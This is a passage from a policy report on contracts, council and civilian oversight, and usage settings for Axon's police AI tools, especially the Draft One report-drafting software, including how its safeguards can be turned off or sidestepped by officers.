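Axon has removed its promises to disclose limitations and fix anomalies promptly from the AI section of its terms. It still promises to test for bias and reliability, but not to show customers the results. Version 25 provided all software "as is", but in July Axon added a warranty that its software will work materially as its documentation describes. The warranty's usefulness depends on what the documentation says, so a buyer should attach that too. If the documentation contains no error rate, the buyer can't show that a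 high error rate breaches the warranty.

These terms would not help the driver in the earlier example about the pills. The customer is responsible for verifying AI-generated reports. Axon limits its liability for services to the fees for the previous 12 months, and nobody outside the agreement has rights under it. Clackamas County got Axon to agree to defend it against claims over injuries caused by Axon's negligence. A court would have to decide whether a wrongful arrest based on a bad transcript qualifies, but Axon's standard terms offer such protection only for intellectual property claims.

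Axon also treats its prices as confidential, as far as the law allows. Public records laws limit this secrecy, and the prices in Flagstaff, Cedar Rapids and Clackamas are all public. But the duty to notify Axon before releasing records can delay their release, and a cautious records officer may refuse a request that the law requires her to grant. Under the Clackamas addendum, Oregon's public records law takes precedence, and Axon must defend its own claims to secrecy. A city should also make test results and AI settings public, except for details that would help someone break into the system.

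### New AI functions

Axon's right to change features without notice covers AI, because its definition of cloud services includes AI features and later enhancements. The contract should require written notice and keep each new AI function off until a named official accepts it. The notice should describe the function's data, output and known errors. Security fixes and warnings about poor transcripts should be exempt, because delaying them could do harm.

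In Cedar Rapids, Axon provides a separate training environment for Axon Standards, its software for internal investigations and complaints, for the life of the contract. The police can test new functions there before officers use them. The same arrangement for transcription and report drafting would let a department run a set of old recordings through each new version.

### Leaving

When a contract ends, customers have 90 days to download their content from Axon's cloud, and then Axon deletes it unless the law forbids that. For Axon's 911 products, the period is 30 days. The download is free, but Axon charges for extra help and doesn't guarantee the files will be readable in another system.

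A department with 500 terabytes of recordings would need a connection that carries more than 500 megabits per second, day and night, to download them in 90 days. Axon may also have moved recordings that nobody has opened for six months into slower storage, where each can take up to 24 hours to become available. A one-year download period would be more realistic. The export should include audit logs, AI drafts and the links between recordings and their cases, because the videos are poor evidence without them.

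The price of leaving is the other obstacle. Axon's standard terms let a customer end the contract if Axon breaches it and doesn't correct the breach, or if the money isn't appropriated, but they include no general right to leave. A customer that leaves early may have to pay the difference between what it has paid for discounted equipment and the list price. Only a customer that leaves for lack of funds can avoid this charge by returning the equipment.

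Discounted equipment can make this expensive. The Clackamas quote includes 230 cameras and 240 docks at no charge, which would cost about $276,000 at list price. This is a small part of a $21.1 million contract, but other discounted devices would add to that amount.

Clackamas, like San José, can leave for any reason on 30 days' notice, and then pays for goods and services it has accepted. The summary for the county's board mentioned only the right to leave for lack of funding, so the commissioners may not know they have this broader right. The addendum doesn't expressly cancel the list-price charge, so Axon could argue that the charge still applies. The addendum also sets the contract's expiry at October 1, 2034, although ten years from the estimated start in the quote would end in November 2035. The county should correct the date before it needs the last year of protection.

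Cedar Rapids obtained a narrower right that may be more useful for AI. The city can end the part of the contract covering a product, without penalty, if a new federal, state or local law prohibits or materially restricts its use of that product. "Local" appears to include the city's own ordinances, so if the council later restricts AI report drafting, the city would have a strong argument that it can stop paying for that software and keep the cameras.

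But the clause doesn't mention refunds. Cedar Rapids is scheduled to pay $1.26 million for the AI plan by August 2027, though according to the quote, the AI license doesn't start until September 1, 2027. San Diego's contract requires Axon to refund prepaid amounts in proportion to the unused time, and Cedar Rapids should have asked for the same.

### Templates and federal rules

Cities can start from free templates published by the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José started. One is a fact sheet on which the vendor describes an AI system's purpose, training data, performance and limitations. Another is a model agreement with terms for AI purchases. The fact sheet is easier to use because a vendor can fill it in without changing its contract. But the answers bind the vendor only if the city attaches the sheet to the contract and requires the vendor to update it.

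An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-22, sets rules for federal purchases of AI. It directs agencies to prohibit vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without explicit consent, to protect their ability to move data to another vendor, and to include contract terms on notice of new AI features. The memorandum doesn't bind local police, but a city can cite it if a vendor calls such requests unusual, particularly if that vendor also sells to federal agencies.

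Clackamas County's addendum is a general county form, last revised in 2019, which the county also used for the *Governmental Contracting Addendum* in the district attorney's purchase. The form has good terms on audits, secrecy and exit but none on AI. Another county could probably get much of what it needs by adding a page of AI clauses to its own standard form.

### What a small department can get

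A department with 20 officers has little influence over Axon and may have no lawyer who knows the subject, so it should start with terms that cost Axon little or that Axon has already accepted elsewhere. The estimates in the last column are judgments based on those precedents.

| Subject | Wording to propose | Chance for a small department |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The attached terms apply until both parties sign new ones. | Good; Fulshear attached a fixed version |
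| Ownership | The city owns its recordings, transcripts, AI drafts, search histories and logs, whatever the terms of individual products. | Good for content, fair for logs |
| Product development | Axon will not use city data to develop products, even after removing identifying details. | Very good for the basic program; an email is enough |
| Subpoenas | Axon refers requests to the city and, unless a court forbids it, gives ten business days' notice before disclosure. | Fair |
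| Audits | The city and reviewers it appoints may test the software, compare it with other products and publish the results. | Fair |
| New functions | Each new AI function stays off until a named official accepts it in writing. | Poor if Axon has to build a switch, good if one exists |
| Tests and errors | Axon provides its accuracy tests and reports material errors within ten business days. | Fair for errors, poor for full test results |
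| Secrecy | Public records law prevails, and Axon defends its own claims to secrecy. | Good; Clackamas has this |
| Export | Axon keeps all evidence and logs available for a year and exports them in a documented format at a fixed price. | Fair |
| Exit | The city may drop any AI product on 30 days' notice, with a refund for unused time and no list-price charge. | Fair; good if limited to changes in the law |

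Small departments can also use terms that a larger customer has negotiated. San Diego's contract allows other public agencies in California to use its terms if Axon agrees. That contract covers only a survey service, but a county or state could negotiate the same provision for body cameras and AI. A department with 20 officers could then ask Axon for terms it had already accepted.

If Axon refuses everything else, the department should still send the opt-out email, save a dated copy of the terms, and keep the AI products on a separate quote with a term of a year or two, so that it can negotiate again when the quote expires. None of these steps requires Axon to change the wording of its agreement.

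## Getting approval from councils and civilian oversight bodies

Contract terms bind the vendor but don't determine whether the police may use the software at all. In most American cities, the only public decision is the council's vote on spending, which usually covers cameras, Tasers, storage and AI together. More than 20 cities and counties also have a surveillance technology ordinance, which requires police to get elected officials' approval for surveillance tools and the rules for using them. How much control these laws give over AI in an evidence platform depends mainly on how they define surveillance and who can refuse approval.

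### The steps in Berkeley

Berkeley, California, passed its surveillance ordinance, chapter 2.99 of the municipal code, in 2018. The police need the council's approval before they buy a surveillance tool, seek a grant for one, accept one as a gift, or use an approved tool in a new way. A free trial therefore also needs a vote.

City staff first write an impact report, which Berkeley calls an acquisition report. It covers the tool's purpose, cost, and effects on civil liberties, as well as the alternatives and the experience of other cities. Staff also draft a use policy, which sets out who may use the tool and for what purposes, how long the city keeps the data, and who else may receive it. The Police Accountability Board, Berkeley's civilian oversight body, reviews the policy and can support it, object to it, or suggest changes.

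The council then decides at a public meeting. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and concerns, that safeguards are in place, that the tool doesn't unduly burden civil liberties, and that the city has no reasonable alternative. *Recommendations for the Use of AI Police Report Technology and CVSA* (2025), a review by the Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center at the university's law school, summarizes these required findings. After approval, the police report every year on how they used the tool, and the council can change the policy.

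A council would find it hard to justify the last finding for report-drafting software, since the Manchester trial showed no significant time saving over writing reports the usual way. But the ordinance sets no standard of proof, so a council that wants the software can rely on the chief's estimate of the time it saves. The quality of the impact report therefore matters more than the wording of the test.

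These questions would make each step useful for AI:

| Step | Who acts | Questions to add for report-drafting software |
|---|---|---|
| Impact report | City staff and police | How often does the current version make serious errors, and on whose recordings did anyone test it? |
| Use policy | City staff and police | Which incidents may officers use it for, and who may change its settings? |
| Board review | Civilian oversight body | Can the board see original drafts and audit logs? |
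| Hearing and findings | Council | Would templates or dictation save as much time for less money? |
| Annual report | Police, then council | How many reports did it draft, what errors did people find, and which functions did the vendor add? |

### Whether software counts as surveillance

None of these steps happens if the city decides that the software is not surveillance technology. Draft One has no camera or microphone. It works on audio that a body camera has already recorded, under a policy the council may have approved years ago. A police department could reasonably argue that the camera does the surveillance and the software only helps with paperwork.

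The Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center disagrees, arguing that the software falls under the ordinance because it can capture information associated with individuals or groups. The software has no sensors of its own, but it depends on a device that has them and turns the footage into "a novel form of information" about people.

This argument is too broad. Taken literally, it would require a hearing on the word processor an officer uses to type a report after watching a recording, because her report also contains new information about people. The ordinance's own examples better support the center's conclusion. They include software for face recognition, gait analysis and social media analysis, all of which can work on material that somebody else has already collected, so Berkeley can't have meant to cover only devices with sensors.

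The argument is stronger for Attribute Search than for report drafting. Without Attribute Search, no department would have enough hours to find everyone with a red backpack in a year of footage. The software makes this new kind of search practical, which is what people usually fear from surveillance. Without report drafting software, the officer would still have written a report about the same people. The main danger of the drafting software is a false statement in the report. A surveillance ordinance is a slightly odd way to prevent one, although its hearing and annual report are still useful.

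Berkeley could avoid most of this dispute by treating the AI as a new use of the cameras. The ordinance already covers body-worn cameras, and it requires a vote before the police use an approved tool in a way the council hasn't approved. If the council approved the cameras to record encounters, searching the recordings by clothing is arguably a new use, whether or not the search software itself counts as surveillance technology.

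Other cities define surveillance technology differently, which can change whether AI software needs approval. San Francisco's ordinance expressly includes software and covers tools that process information as well as those that collect it, so it applies to AI more easily. Seattle's also mentions software but exempts police body cameras, so a department there could argue that software used only on body camera footage should be exempt too.

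A broad definition also creates more work for reviewers. San Diego's ordinance covered so many existing tools that the city couldn't review them all in time, and the council extended the deadline and later narrowed the law. A board with a long list to review may spend as much time on a routine database as on software that drafts evidence. It would be better to require a full hearing for AI functions that search for people, write evidence or score officers, and only a brief notice for minor ones.

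Staff also have to recognize when a product under review uses AI. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, studied Seattle's ordinance and compared it with the laws of five other cities. They found that in notable cases government employees did not realize that technologies under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. This was before AI became a selling point, but no product name in the Clackamas prosecutor's price quote includes "AI", which suggests that the problem remains. An ordinance that depends on staff to flag AI therefore needs an inventory like the one described earlier.

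### Berkeley's review of report drafting

Hansel Aguilar, Berkeley's Director of Police Accountability, proposed a policy review of Draft One, and a majority of the city's civilian Police Accountability Board accepted the proposal. At his request, the law school's center wrote the report, dated July 9, 2025. The report also covered a second technology, and its treatment of that technology helps in judging its advice on Draft One.

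That other technology was the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer, which supposedly detects lies from tiny tremors in a speaker's voice. The Berkeley police were using it. The center cited a field test in which it caught only about 15% of lies about drug use, and an experiment in which it was right almost exactly half the time. It also warned that an innocent suspect may confess when a machine's result suggests that nobody believes him. The center told the city to ban the analyzer and cancel its contracts. For Draft One, which the department did not use, the center found too little evidence to reach a verdict and listed five unknowns.

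The center first raised bias, citing research in which GPT-4, the model behind Draft One at the time, showed prejudice against African American Vernacular English. It thought transcription might avoid the problem because transcribing doesn't require the model to draw conclusions. But Draft One transcribes with a separate speech model, which could transcribe a speaker's dialect incorrectly, and the language model could then describe the speaker less favorably. A pilot should check for both problems, and research on GPT-4 is weak evidence about the models Axon may use now.

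The center also asked how often officers catch the software's mistakes. It distinguished invented content from attribution errors, such as assigning an officer's command to the person who received it. The false statement about the pills in the earlier example was an attribution error. Axon relies on the officer's review to catch such errors. The center doubted that officers would catch them, because experience with other police technology suggests that officers trust a system's output even after warnings. Experienced officers missed planted errors in Carnegie Mellon's exercise, which supports that doubt.

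The center's criminal law experts believed that report writing keeps officers from more useful work and that effective software would save Berkeley overtime. But the only trial the center could cite was Manchester's, which it considered inconclusive, partly because the officers were new to the tool.

The section on data is the most specific to Berkeley. The city limits its cooperation with immigration enforcement and has committed to protecting abortion rights. The center warned that neither commitment binds Axon, which could have to give federal authorities recordings of undocumented residents, or of women who had traveled to Berkeley for abortions. It added that giving a vendor complete access to reports and video might weaken their legal confidentiality. A state law signed in October 2025 has since addressed part of this concern. It prohibits technology companies from selling or sharing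 the data they collect through AI-written reports, according to Voice of San Diego, a local news organization. A ban on voluntary sharing leaves open what happens when a court orders disclosure, so the contract's subpoena clause matters.

The last unknown was how courts would treat the reports. The center wrote that constitutional protections "likely make AI generated police reports inadmissible in criminal cases", because a defendant has the right to cross-examine witnesses and nobody can cross-examine software. That seems too strong, since the officer who signs the report can still testify, and a court can hear her without admitting the report. The center's point about hearings outside criminal court is more convincing. People in immigration court or at a driver's license hearing have no Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer, so a false sentence in a report may get less scrutiny there than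 at a trial.

The center advised the council to wait for more research or to run a pilot with a research institution. A city that doesn't yet use the software loses little by waiting, but if every city waits, nobody does the research, so a pilot is the better choice. The center also suggested that it help validate the software, along with technical experts from the university. It is probably well qualified, but a city should choose its evaluator independently of whoever recommended the evaluation.

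If the city did adopt Draft One, the center wanted conditions in the use policy:

- Every AI-assisted report carries a disclosure, and the officer attests to its accuracy under penalty of perjury.
- Officers don't use the software in cases that involve arrests or possible felony charges.
- Axon keeps Berkeley's data separate from other customers' and deletes it after a set period.
- The Police Accountability Board and the director get the data they need to audit the software.
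- Independent experts test accuracy and bias before officers use it, and the city keeps testing as the software changes.
- The council sets measures of success, and changes the policy or stops using the software if it fails them.

The last condition is the most valuable because it commits the council to a decision after the excitement of the purchase has passed. It needs specific thresholds to work, such as a minimum time saving per report and a maximum rate of serious errors, but the center didn't suggest any. The ban on using AI to draft reports about arrests and felonies would prevent most of the worst harm, though it would also exclude many of the long reports where officers hope to save time. The audit condition depends on the software keeping adequate records. EFF found that Draft One left no record of whether the officer or the AI had written a passage, so a board with full access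 could still be unable to trace an error.

The center's review was wrong to describe Draft One as the only report-drafting AI on the market. The COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports local policing, had already described two such products in January 2025, Draft One and Truleo's Field Notes. Other parts of the review are now out of date. Motorola and Code Four also sell competing products, so the city could compare products in its pilot. The disclosure was a good idea when the center wrote the review, and California law now requires it.

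The recommendation on Draft One was easy to follow because the police did not use such software and the council had no purchase to vote on. It is not yet clear whether the board could stop a chief who wanted to use the software. The voice stress analyzer was a harder test because the center was asking the police to give something up.

### The ten-year contract in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, a civilian body has far more formal power. The Board of Police Commissioners heads the police department, and its civilian members set policy and approve contracts. In September 2026 it considered a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon. According to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026), the package includes more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras that read license plates, thousands of replacement body cameras, Tasers, cloud storage and Draft One. The commission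 approved the contract by three votes to none.

A Los Angeles Police Department memo set out a plan to release Draft One to officers in phases from January, once the contract was signed and the department was ready. This would be a major change in how officers in one of the country's largest police forces write evidence, but in the dispute that followed, council members and the press concentrated on license plate readers. The police commission already had that critical subject to consider in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026).

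The commission also approved a separate three-month pilot in which Axon would put plate-reading cameras on streetlights through a subcontractor, Ubicquia, at no cost to the city. Ubicquia says its AI can identify pedestrians and other objects as well as vehicles, so "plate reader" may be too narrow a description of the equipment.

*LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026) reported that, after the two approvals, the ten-year contract went to the council. The free pilot didn't need the council's approval, so members who wanted to discuss it had to take up the commission's decision themselves. MyNewsLA describes their motion as concerning the $235 million contract, but the motion's text refers to an action that "does not require Council approval", which fits only the pilot.

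The motion's sponsors, Hugo Soto-Martinez and Marqueece Harris-Dawson, wrote that they mainly wanted to give the public another chance to learn about the new privacy rules and council members a chance to question the department, and did not necessarily want a veto. The motion at least partly achieved this. *Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns* (Jany, 2026) reported that the council voted to delay the pilot while officials reviewed the safeguards.

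Three weeks later the Los Angeles City Council voted 9 to 6 to veto the pilot, but it went ahead because a veto needed ten votes (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). The same split would have stopped the pilot under a rule like Berkeley's, which requires the council to approve a tool before the police use it.

The council's power over the ten-year contract is also limited, because the contract could be approved without a council vote. In a report on an earlier Axon contract, for in-car video, the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer (2022) explained that the council must approve contracts longer than three years, but that a contract counts as approved if the council doesn't act within 60 days. If the same rule applies and the 60 days began with the commission's vote on September 22, they ended on November 21. They probably began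 later, because the 2022 contract first spent about a month with the mayor's office and the administrative officer.

No council vote on the $235 million contract had been reported by early December, and the contract may go through without one if the council doesn't act before the deadline. To question Draft One, the council would have to put the contract on its agenda before then and find a majority.

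An AI function can also come before the commission as a detail in another request. In June 2026 the commission approved a budget change for a $1 million federal grant, described in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *2022 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* (2026). Half the money would go to a contract to combine body camera and in-car video, "with algorithms to conduct word searches". The police chief's letter mentions the algorithms once, in the request for authority to sign a contract. Its explanation of the money's purpose describes only a "comprehensive digital evidence management system".

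The letter doesn't cover how accurate the searches would be, who could run them, or whether an officer would need a reason. The attached budget includes overtime for staff who help with the automatic tagging of recordings, which also warrants questions. It also shows that the grant had paid for four project staff to attend an Axon seminar on body cameras and policies for them. The seminar cost only $3,847, but it meant that the department learned about policies for the equipment from the company selling it. The grant was due to end on September 30, less than four months after the commission's vote, which left little time for a separate debate about the search function.

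### Advice and the power to block

Boards elsewhere have objected to police technology often enough to show what their objections can achieve. The clearest cases concern cameras and plate readers, not report drafting, but the powers involved would be the same:

| Place and technology | Who objected | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, streetlight cameras with plate readers, 2023 | Privacy Advisory Board | Advice | The council approved them |
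| Seattle, street cameras and software to combine video feeds, 2024 | Community Surveillance Working Group | Advice | The council approved them |
| Oakland, Flock plate readers, 2025 | Privacy Advisory Commission | Advice | The council approved them |
| Los Angeles, streetlight plate readers, 2026 | Nine of 15 council members | Veto with ten votes | The pilot went ahead |

In all three cities with advisory boards, the board gave its advice and the council overruled it. Berkeley's council can also approve a policy over its board's objection. An advisory board can still get a shorter retention period or a narrower use policy before a proposal reaches the council, and such changes attract less attention than a rejected contract. A police chief may also decide not to propose a tool that the board would certainly oppose. But an advisory board probably won't stop a product that the police and most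 of the council want.

Oversight bodies with formal power don't always resist either, as the commission's 3-0 vote in Los Angeles shows. Councils that could have refused have mostly said yes. In late 2026, the council in Fresno, California, approved a new Axon deal with plate readers despite an outcry from residents (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). In September 2025, the council in Chula Vista, near San Diego, voted unanimously to spend $1 million over four years on Axon products that include Draft One. The city's police chief told Voice of San Diego that writing reports can take up to three hours of an officer's shift.

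The chief also said that a small group of Chula Vista officers had begun using the AI tools earlier that year. A trial before the vote can be sensible if the council gets measurements from it, but otherwise it mainly makes it harder for the council to refuse.

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required police to get approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, before using a new surveillance tool. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for it. The supervisors can still reject the tool, but by then the department may have trained its officers and built its routines around it. The rule has some merit, because a year of use could give the supervisors better evidence than an impact report, but it would be much better if it required police to collect that evidence.

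Some councils use the more modest power of delaying a vote. In Glenwood Springs, Colorado, the police proposed a ten-year, $2.4 million Axon bundle that included Draft One, live translation, drones and plate readers. The council postponed its vote to a later meeting and then approved the deal, according to Post Independent's *Glenwood Springs approves Axon public safety technology contract*. Officials expected the deal to save $100,000 to $150,000 a year. A few weeks is enough time to read a contract and request changes, but not to test the software.

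Sacramento's conditional approval was a better use of a council's vote because it gave city staff a reason to negotiate and Axon a reason to agree. The same method could work for report drafting if the council approved the cameras at once but withheld the AI until the police presented a use policy and pilot results. Wu notes that Sacramento's contract also serves the fire department. The conditions should therefore name every department that will use the software, because a policy written for the police may leave one out.

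Some of the strongest opposition has come from groups with no formal role in approval. These include the deputies' union in Pima County and the officers' union in Seattle, where police dropped Truleo's footage-review software in 2023 after the union objected. Unions can bargain over working conditions, and a chief needs their cooperation every day. Residents whose words end up in the reports have no comparable influence, which is a good reason to give their representatives a binding vote.

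When a city writes or amends an ordinance, the default matters more than how broad the oversight board's mandate is. The police should need a majority vote to start using an AI function, including a free one, and silence should never count as approval. If the board remains advisory, the ordinance can require the council to answer the board's objections in writing before voting. This small duty would make council members explain why, for example, they accept a drafting tool that nobody has tested on the city's own recordings.

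### Rules in the EU and the UK

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties based on a system's purpose, whether or not local politicians object to the system. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A program that scored an officer's calm from her tone might break that ban. The Act classifies AI that police use to judge the reliability of evidence as high-risk. It does the same for software that evaluates workers' behavior, which would very likely include most footage-review software.

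The EU's high-risk list doesn't name report drafting. A vendor could argue that a first draft is only preparation for the officer's own work, though the argument would be weaker if the software also assessed whether a witness was credible. An American city that copied the EU's categories could therefore regulate officers' scores strictly while leaving draft reports almost unregulated.

Under the EU's AI Act, a police force that uses a high-risk system will have to assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies will also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and employers will have to tell workers before using it on them. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The act also creates a database of high-risk systems, but the public can't read the section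 that holds law enforcement entries, so residents would learn less from it than from an impact report like Berkeley's.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form for publishing what an algorithmic tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the organization has found. Central government departments must publish a completed form, or record, for each tool within the standard's scope. Police forces don't have to, although a few have. Publishing a record doesn't give anyone the right to stop the tool. The form is free and fairly thorough, so an American city without an ordinance could ask its police to complete one for each AI function and attach it to the contract before the council votes.

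## Setting safeguards and keeping the AI's draft

After a council approves report-drafting software, an administrator in the police department decides how officers will use it. A few checkboxes on Draft One's settings page determine which incidents the software may write about, how much an officer has to do before she can submit a draft, and whether the department keeps the text the AI produced. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on May 18, describes the settings in enough detail to apply them to the earlier example of the driver and the pills.

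### Blocking some incidents

Before Draft One writes a draft, the officer enters the type of incident, the level of the charges and whether police made an arrest. The department can block drafts by charge level, whenever there was an arrest, or for any of 12 incident types, including traffic incidents, domestic disputes and sexual offenses. By default, Draft One doesn't write reports on felonies or arrests, but an administrator can lift both blocks.

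The defaults are sensible, because an error does the most harm when someone may go to jail. But they depend on what the officer knows when she writes the report. If the officers in the example let the driver go that night, the one writing the report can truthfully enter a drug-related incident with no arrest and no charge, and Draft One will write it. A prosecutor who reads the report weeks later may file a felony charge.

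An officer can also get around a block on purpose. If Draft One blocks a report about a felony, she can go back and enter a misdemeanor instead. The audit log records what she enters with each request. Axon points out that administrators can use the log to see when someone changed the details after a block, but this only deters officers if somebody reads it.

The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allows Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge, which is stricter than Axon's default. According to EFF, many of the resulting reports are about mental health calls and domestic disputes. A false statement in one of these reports is less likely to lead to a conviction, but it could still affect a custody case or how officers approach the same person next time.

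By default, Draft One lets an officer draft only from recordings assigned to her, but the department can extend this to every recording she has permission to use. That may help a detective summarizing other officers' work. However, Draft One writes in the first person unless the department changes that setting too, so the detective could get a draft that uses "I" to describe a scene she never visited.

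The other is a permission to play video and audio. New user roles in Axon Evidence don't include it by default, although people in those roles can still read transcripts and use Draft One. An officer could therefore write a report from a recording she can't play. The department should check this permission before anyone starts using the software, because an officer needs to hear the recording to find out who mentioned the pills.

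### Checking that the officer has read the draft

An officer can't submit the report until she has dealt with the bracketed gaps in the draft. As further checks, the department can have errors planted in the draft and require a minimum amount of editing.

Planted errors are absurd sentences that the software adds when the officer inserts the draft into her report. One of Axon's examples involves a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't submit the report or copy the full draft until she has removed every planted error. Removing them shows that she has at least looked through the text. But she could skim for absurd sentences without taking in the sentence about the pills, which looks ordinary.

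More plausible errors, like those in Carnegie Mellon's exercise, would be a better test. But planting them in real reports would be reckless, because the software might fail to stop one before the report is filed. According to EFF, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers bypass its safeguards against unread reports at least three times. Plausible errors belong in training that uses old recordings and reports nobody will file.

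The minimum edit requires the officer to change 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. The department can refuse reports that fall short or just warn the officer. With a 10% rule, the officer must change 40 words of a 400-word draft. Under Axon's rules on what counts as a change, an officer could reach 40 in several ways without correcting anything. The table assumes that the software counts each moved word once.

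| Edit to a 400-word draft | Words that count | Enough for a 10% rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Move a 40-word paragraph from the end to the beginning | 40 | Yes |
| Delete an accurate 40-word paragraph | 40 | Yes |
| Fill four gaps with ten new words each | 40 | Yes |
| Remove planted errors totaling 40 words | 0 | No |
| Change "The driver" to "My partner" in the sentence about the pills | 2 | No |

Only the correction in the last row would have helped the driver, and it changes half a percent of the draft. Raising the requirement to 40% wouldn't make the officer any more likely to make that correction. She would have to change 160 words, and if most of the draft was accurate, she would spend her time rewording correct sentences or moving paragraphs around. A 10% rule does little harm, and filling the gaps will often satisfy it, but a department shouldn't treat compliance as evidence that officers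 check facts.

The acknowledgment comes last, and the officer signs it by typing her name. In the default version, she states that she has reviewed the report in detail, that she believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection", and that she is willing to testify to its accuracy. The department can write its own version and probably should, because an officer who didn't notice her partner's remark has no recollection of it to compare with the draft, and the detective in the earlier case wasn't at the scene.

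A better statement would have the officer confirm that she played the recording for every remark the report attributes to a person. That takes a few minutes and relies on her honesty, but it directly addresses the mistake in the example. None of the settings in Axon's guide requires an officer to play the recording.

The signing rule also has a gap for departments that use another company's records management system. Their officers copy the text out of Draft One, and they can copy up to half of the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks for a signature. For a 400-word draft, that is about 200 words in five pieces. The sentence about the pills has 47 characters, so the officer could copy it without signing. The log would then show a request for a draft but no signature, just as it would if she had thrown the draft away.

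### Departments that switched safeguards off

In 2025 the journalist Tekendra Parmar reported in Mother Jones, based on government documents, that police departments were disabling these safeguards. *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), a Marketplace interview with Parmar, says that many of the departments trying Draft One didn't disclose that they were using AI to write reports, so prosecutors and defense lawyers might not know. Axon had built in safeguards to prevent this and to remove errors.

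Departments near one another have made opposite choices about planted errors. In August 2025, Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that the police in Arvada and Westminster had disabled them, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them. But a sergeant in Frederick told Axon in an email obtained by EFF that the department could find its AI-assisted reports while automatic disclosure was on, but not after the department turned it off.

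"Disabling" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Axon's guide explains how to turn on planted errors and the minimum edit, which suggests that both are off until an administrator enables them. A department that never changed the settings would not have disabled anything. The difference doesn't matter to the driver, because the officer's report goes through the same few checks either way.

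Departments most likely leave the checks off to save time, as the trial in Summit County, Utah, suggests. Axon sells Draft One mainly on its time savings, and it lets each customer decide how much of that time to give up for checks. A chief who has told the council that officers will get hours back has an incentive to choose the faster settings.

Some departments would also rather avoid attention. After a public records request about AI-written reports, an administrator in Frederick's police department wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." EFF published the email and treats it as the best summary of the problem. The remark is embarrassing, but it comes from one person and doesn't show why Arvada or Westminster chose their settings.

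A council can deal with this when it approves the software by writing the settings into the use policy. The policy would list the blocked incidents, the checks, the wording of the acknowledgment and the disclosure, and would require the chief to report any change. Otherwise, anyone with permission to edit the agency's settings can lift the block on felonies in a few seconds. The log records who changed which setting, but the council won't find out unless someone in the department checks the log and reports the change.

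Residents can ask for the settings too. EFF's guide to records requests suggests asking for a screenshot of the settings page. The police in Campbell, California, provided one, which showed that they were using Axon's default acknowledgment and footer. Some other agencies claimed that the settings were exempt from disclosure, though it is hard to see why a list of incident types needs to be secret.

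### Why the original drafts disappeared

The settings affect what happens before an officer signs. If someone questions the report later, the department needs records. The most useful one is the AI's original draft, which Draft One didn't save until the end of 2025. In July 2025, after sending requests to dozens of agencies, EFF reported that the software saved neither that draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared once the officer had pasted the text into her report and closed the window.

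Axon designed the product not to store the AI's draft. At a roundtable about the product, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon also listed this as an advantage on a product page, promising a log of each use "without storing the draft itself".

Some departments couldn't tell which reports AI had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of Axon's most heavily promoted customers, told EFF that they could not create a list of them and closed the request. They had given a Politico reporter a similar answer six months earlier. But the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 such reports from December 2024 to March 2025, or at least 25 a day, by searching for "Draft One".

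Palm Beach County and Lafayette used the same software, but only Palm Beach County required officers to leave a disclosure at the end of each report, which gave its records staff something to search for. With a list of those reports, a department can count how often officers use the software, and a reviewer can choose which reports to examine. The list doesn't guarantee access to the reports, however. EFF reduced its requests to ten reports in Palm Beach County and in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, which had a similar rule, because the estimated price of copying them was so high.

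The logs were a poor substitute. They recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgment or changed a setting, but EFF found no way to export these records for a whole department, so a reviewer had to go through them officer by officer or report by report. Monroe County, New York, sent EFF hundreds of pages that didn't mention Draft One.

Axon had better information than its customers. When the Politico reporter asked Frederick for AI-assisted reports in August 2024, an Axon representative first said that there was no filter for them and that making this easy "wasn't a scenario we anticipated". The representative then wrote that Axon tracked such reports internally, and exported the data. A few days later, Axon sent Frederick code it could use to make its own lists. Axon could therefore already answer Lafayette's question, but its product had no built-in way for customers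 to do so themselves.

An Axon director defended the design by comparing Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the software's text with an officer's edits. EFF has the better argument. An officer's own earlier drafts are rarely of interest, but a department needs to see what the software wrote to find out how often it is wrong.

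The company also argued that its other safeguards were enough. A spokesperson told Ars Technica that these include "mandatory human decision-making at crucial points" (*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). In a written reply to an inquiry about Draft One, Axon said the safeguards make the software's use "visible at every stage" to police and the public. Its use was visible to the officer, who knew what she had clicked, but not to the public in Lafayette, where the police themselves couldn't list the reports.

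### California's requirements

Utah passed the first state law on AI-written police reports. The law requires police to give notice when they use AI. Such a notice would have solved Lafayette's problem, because staff can search for it, but it wouldn't show who wrote the sentence about the pills.

California went further with SB 524. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and the law has applied since January 1, 2026. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, a police department has four main duties when AI writes all or part of an official report:

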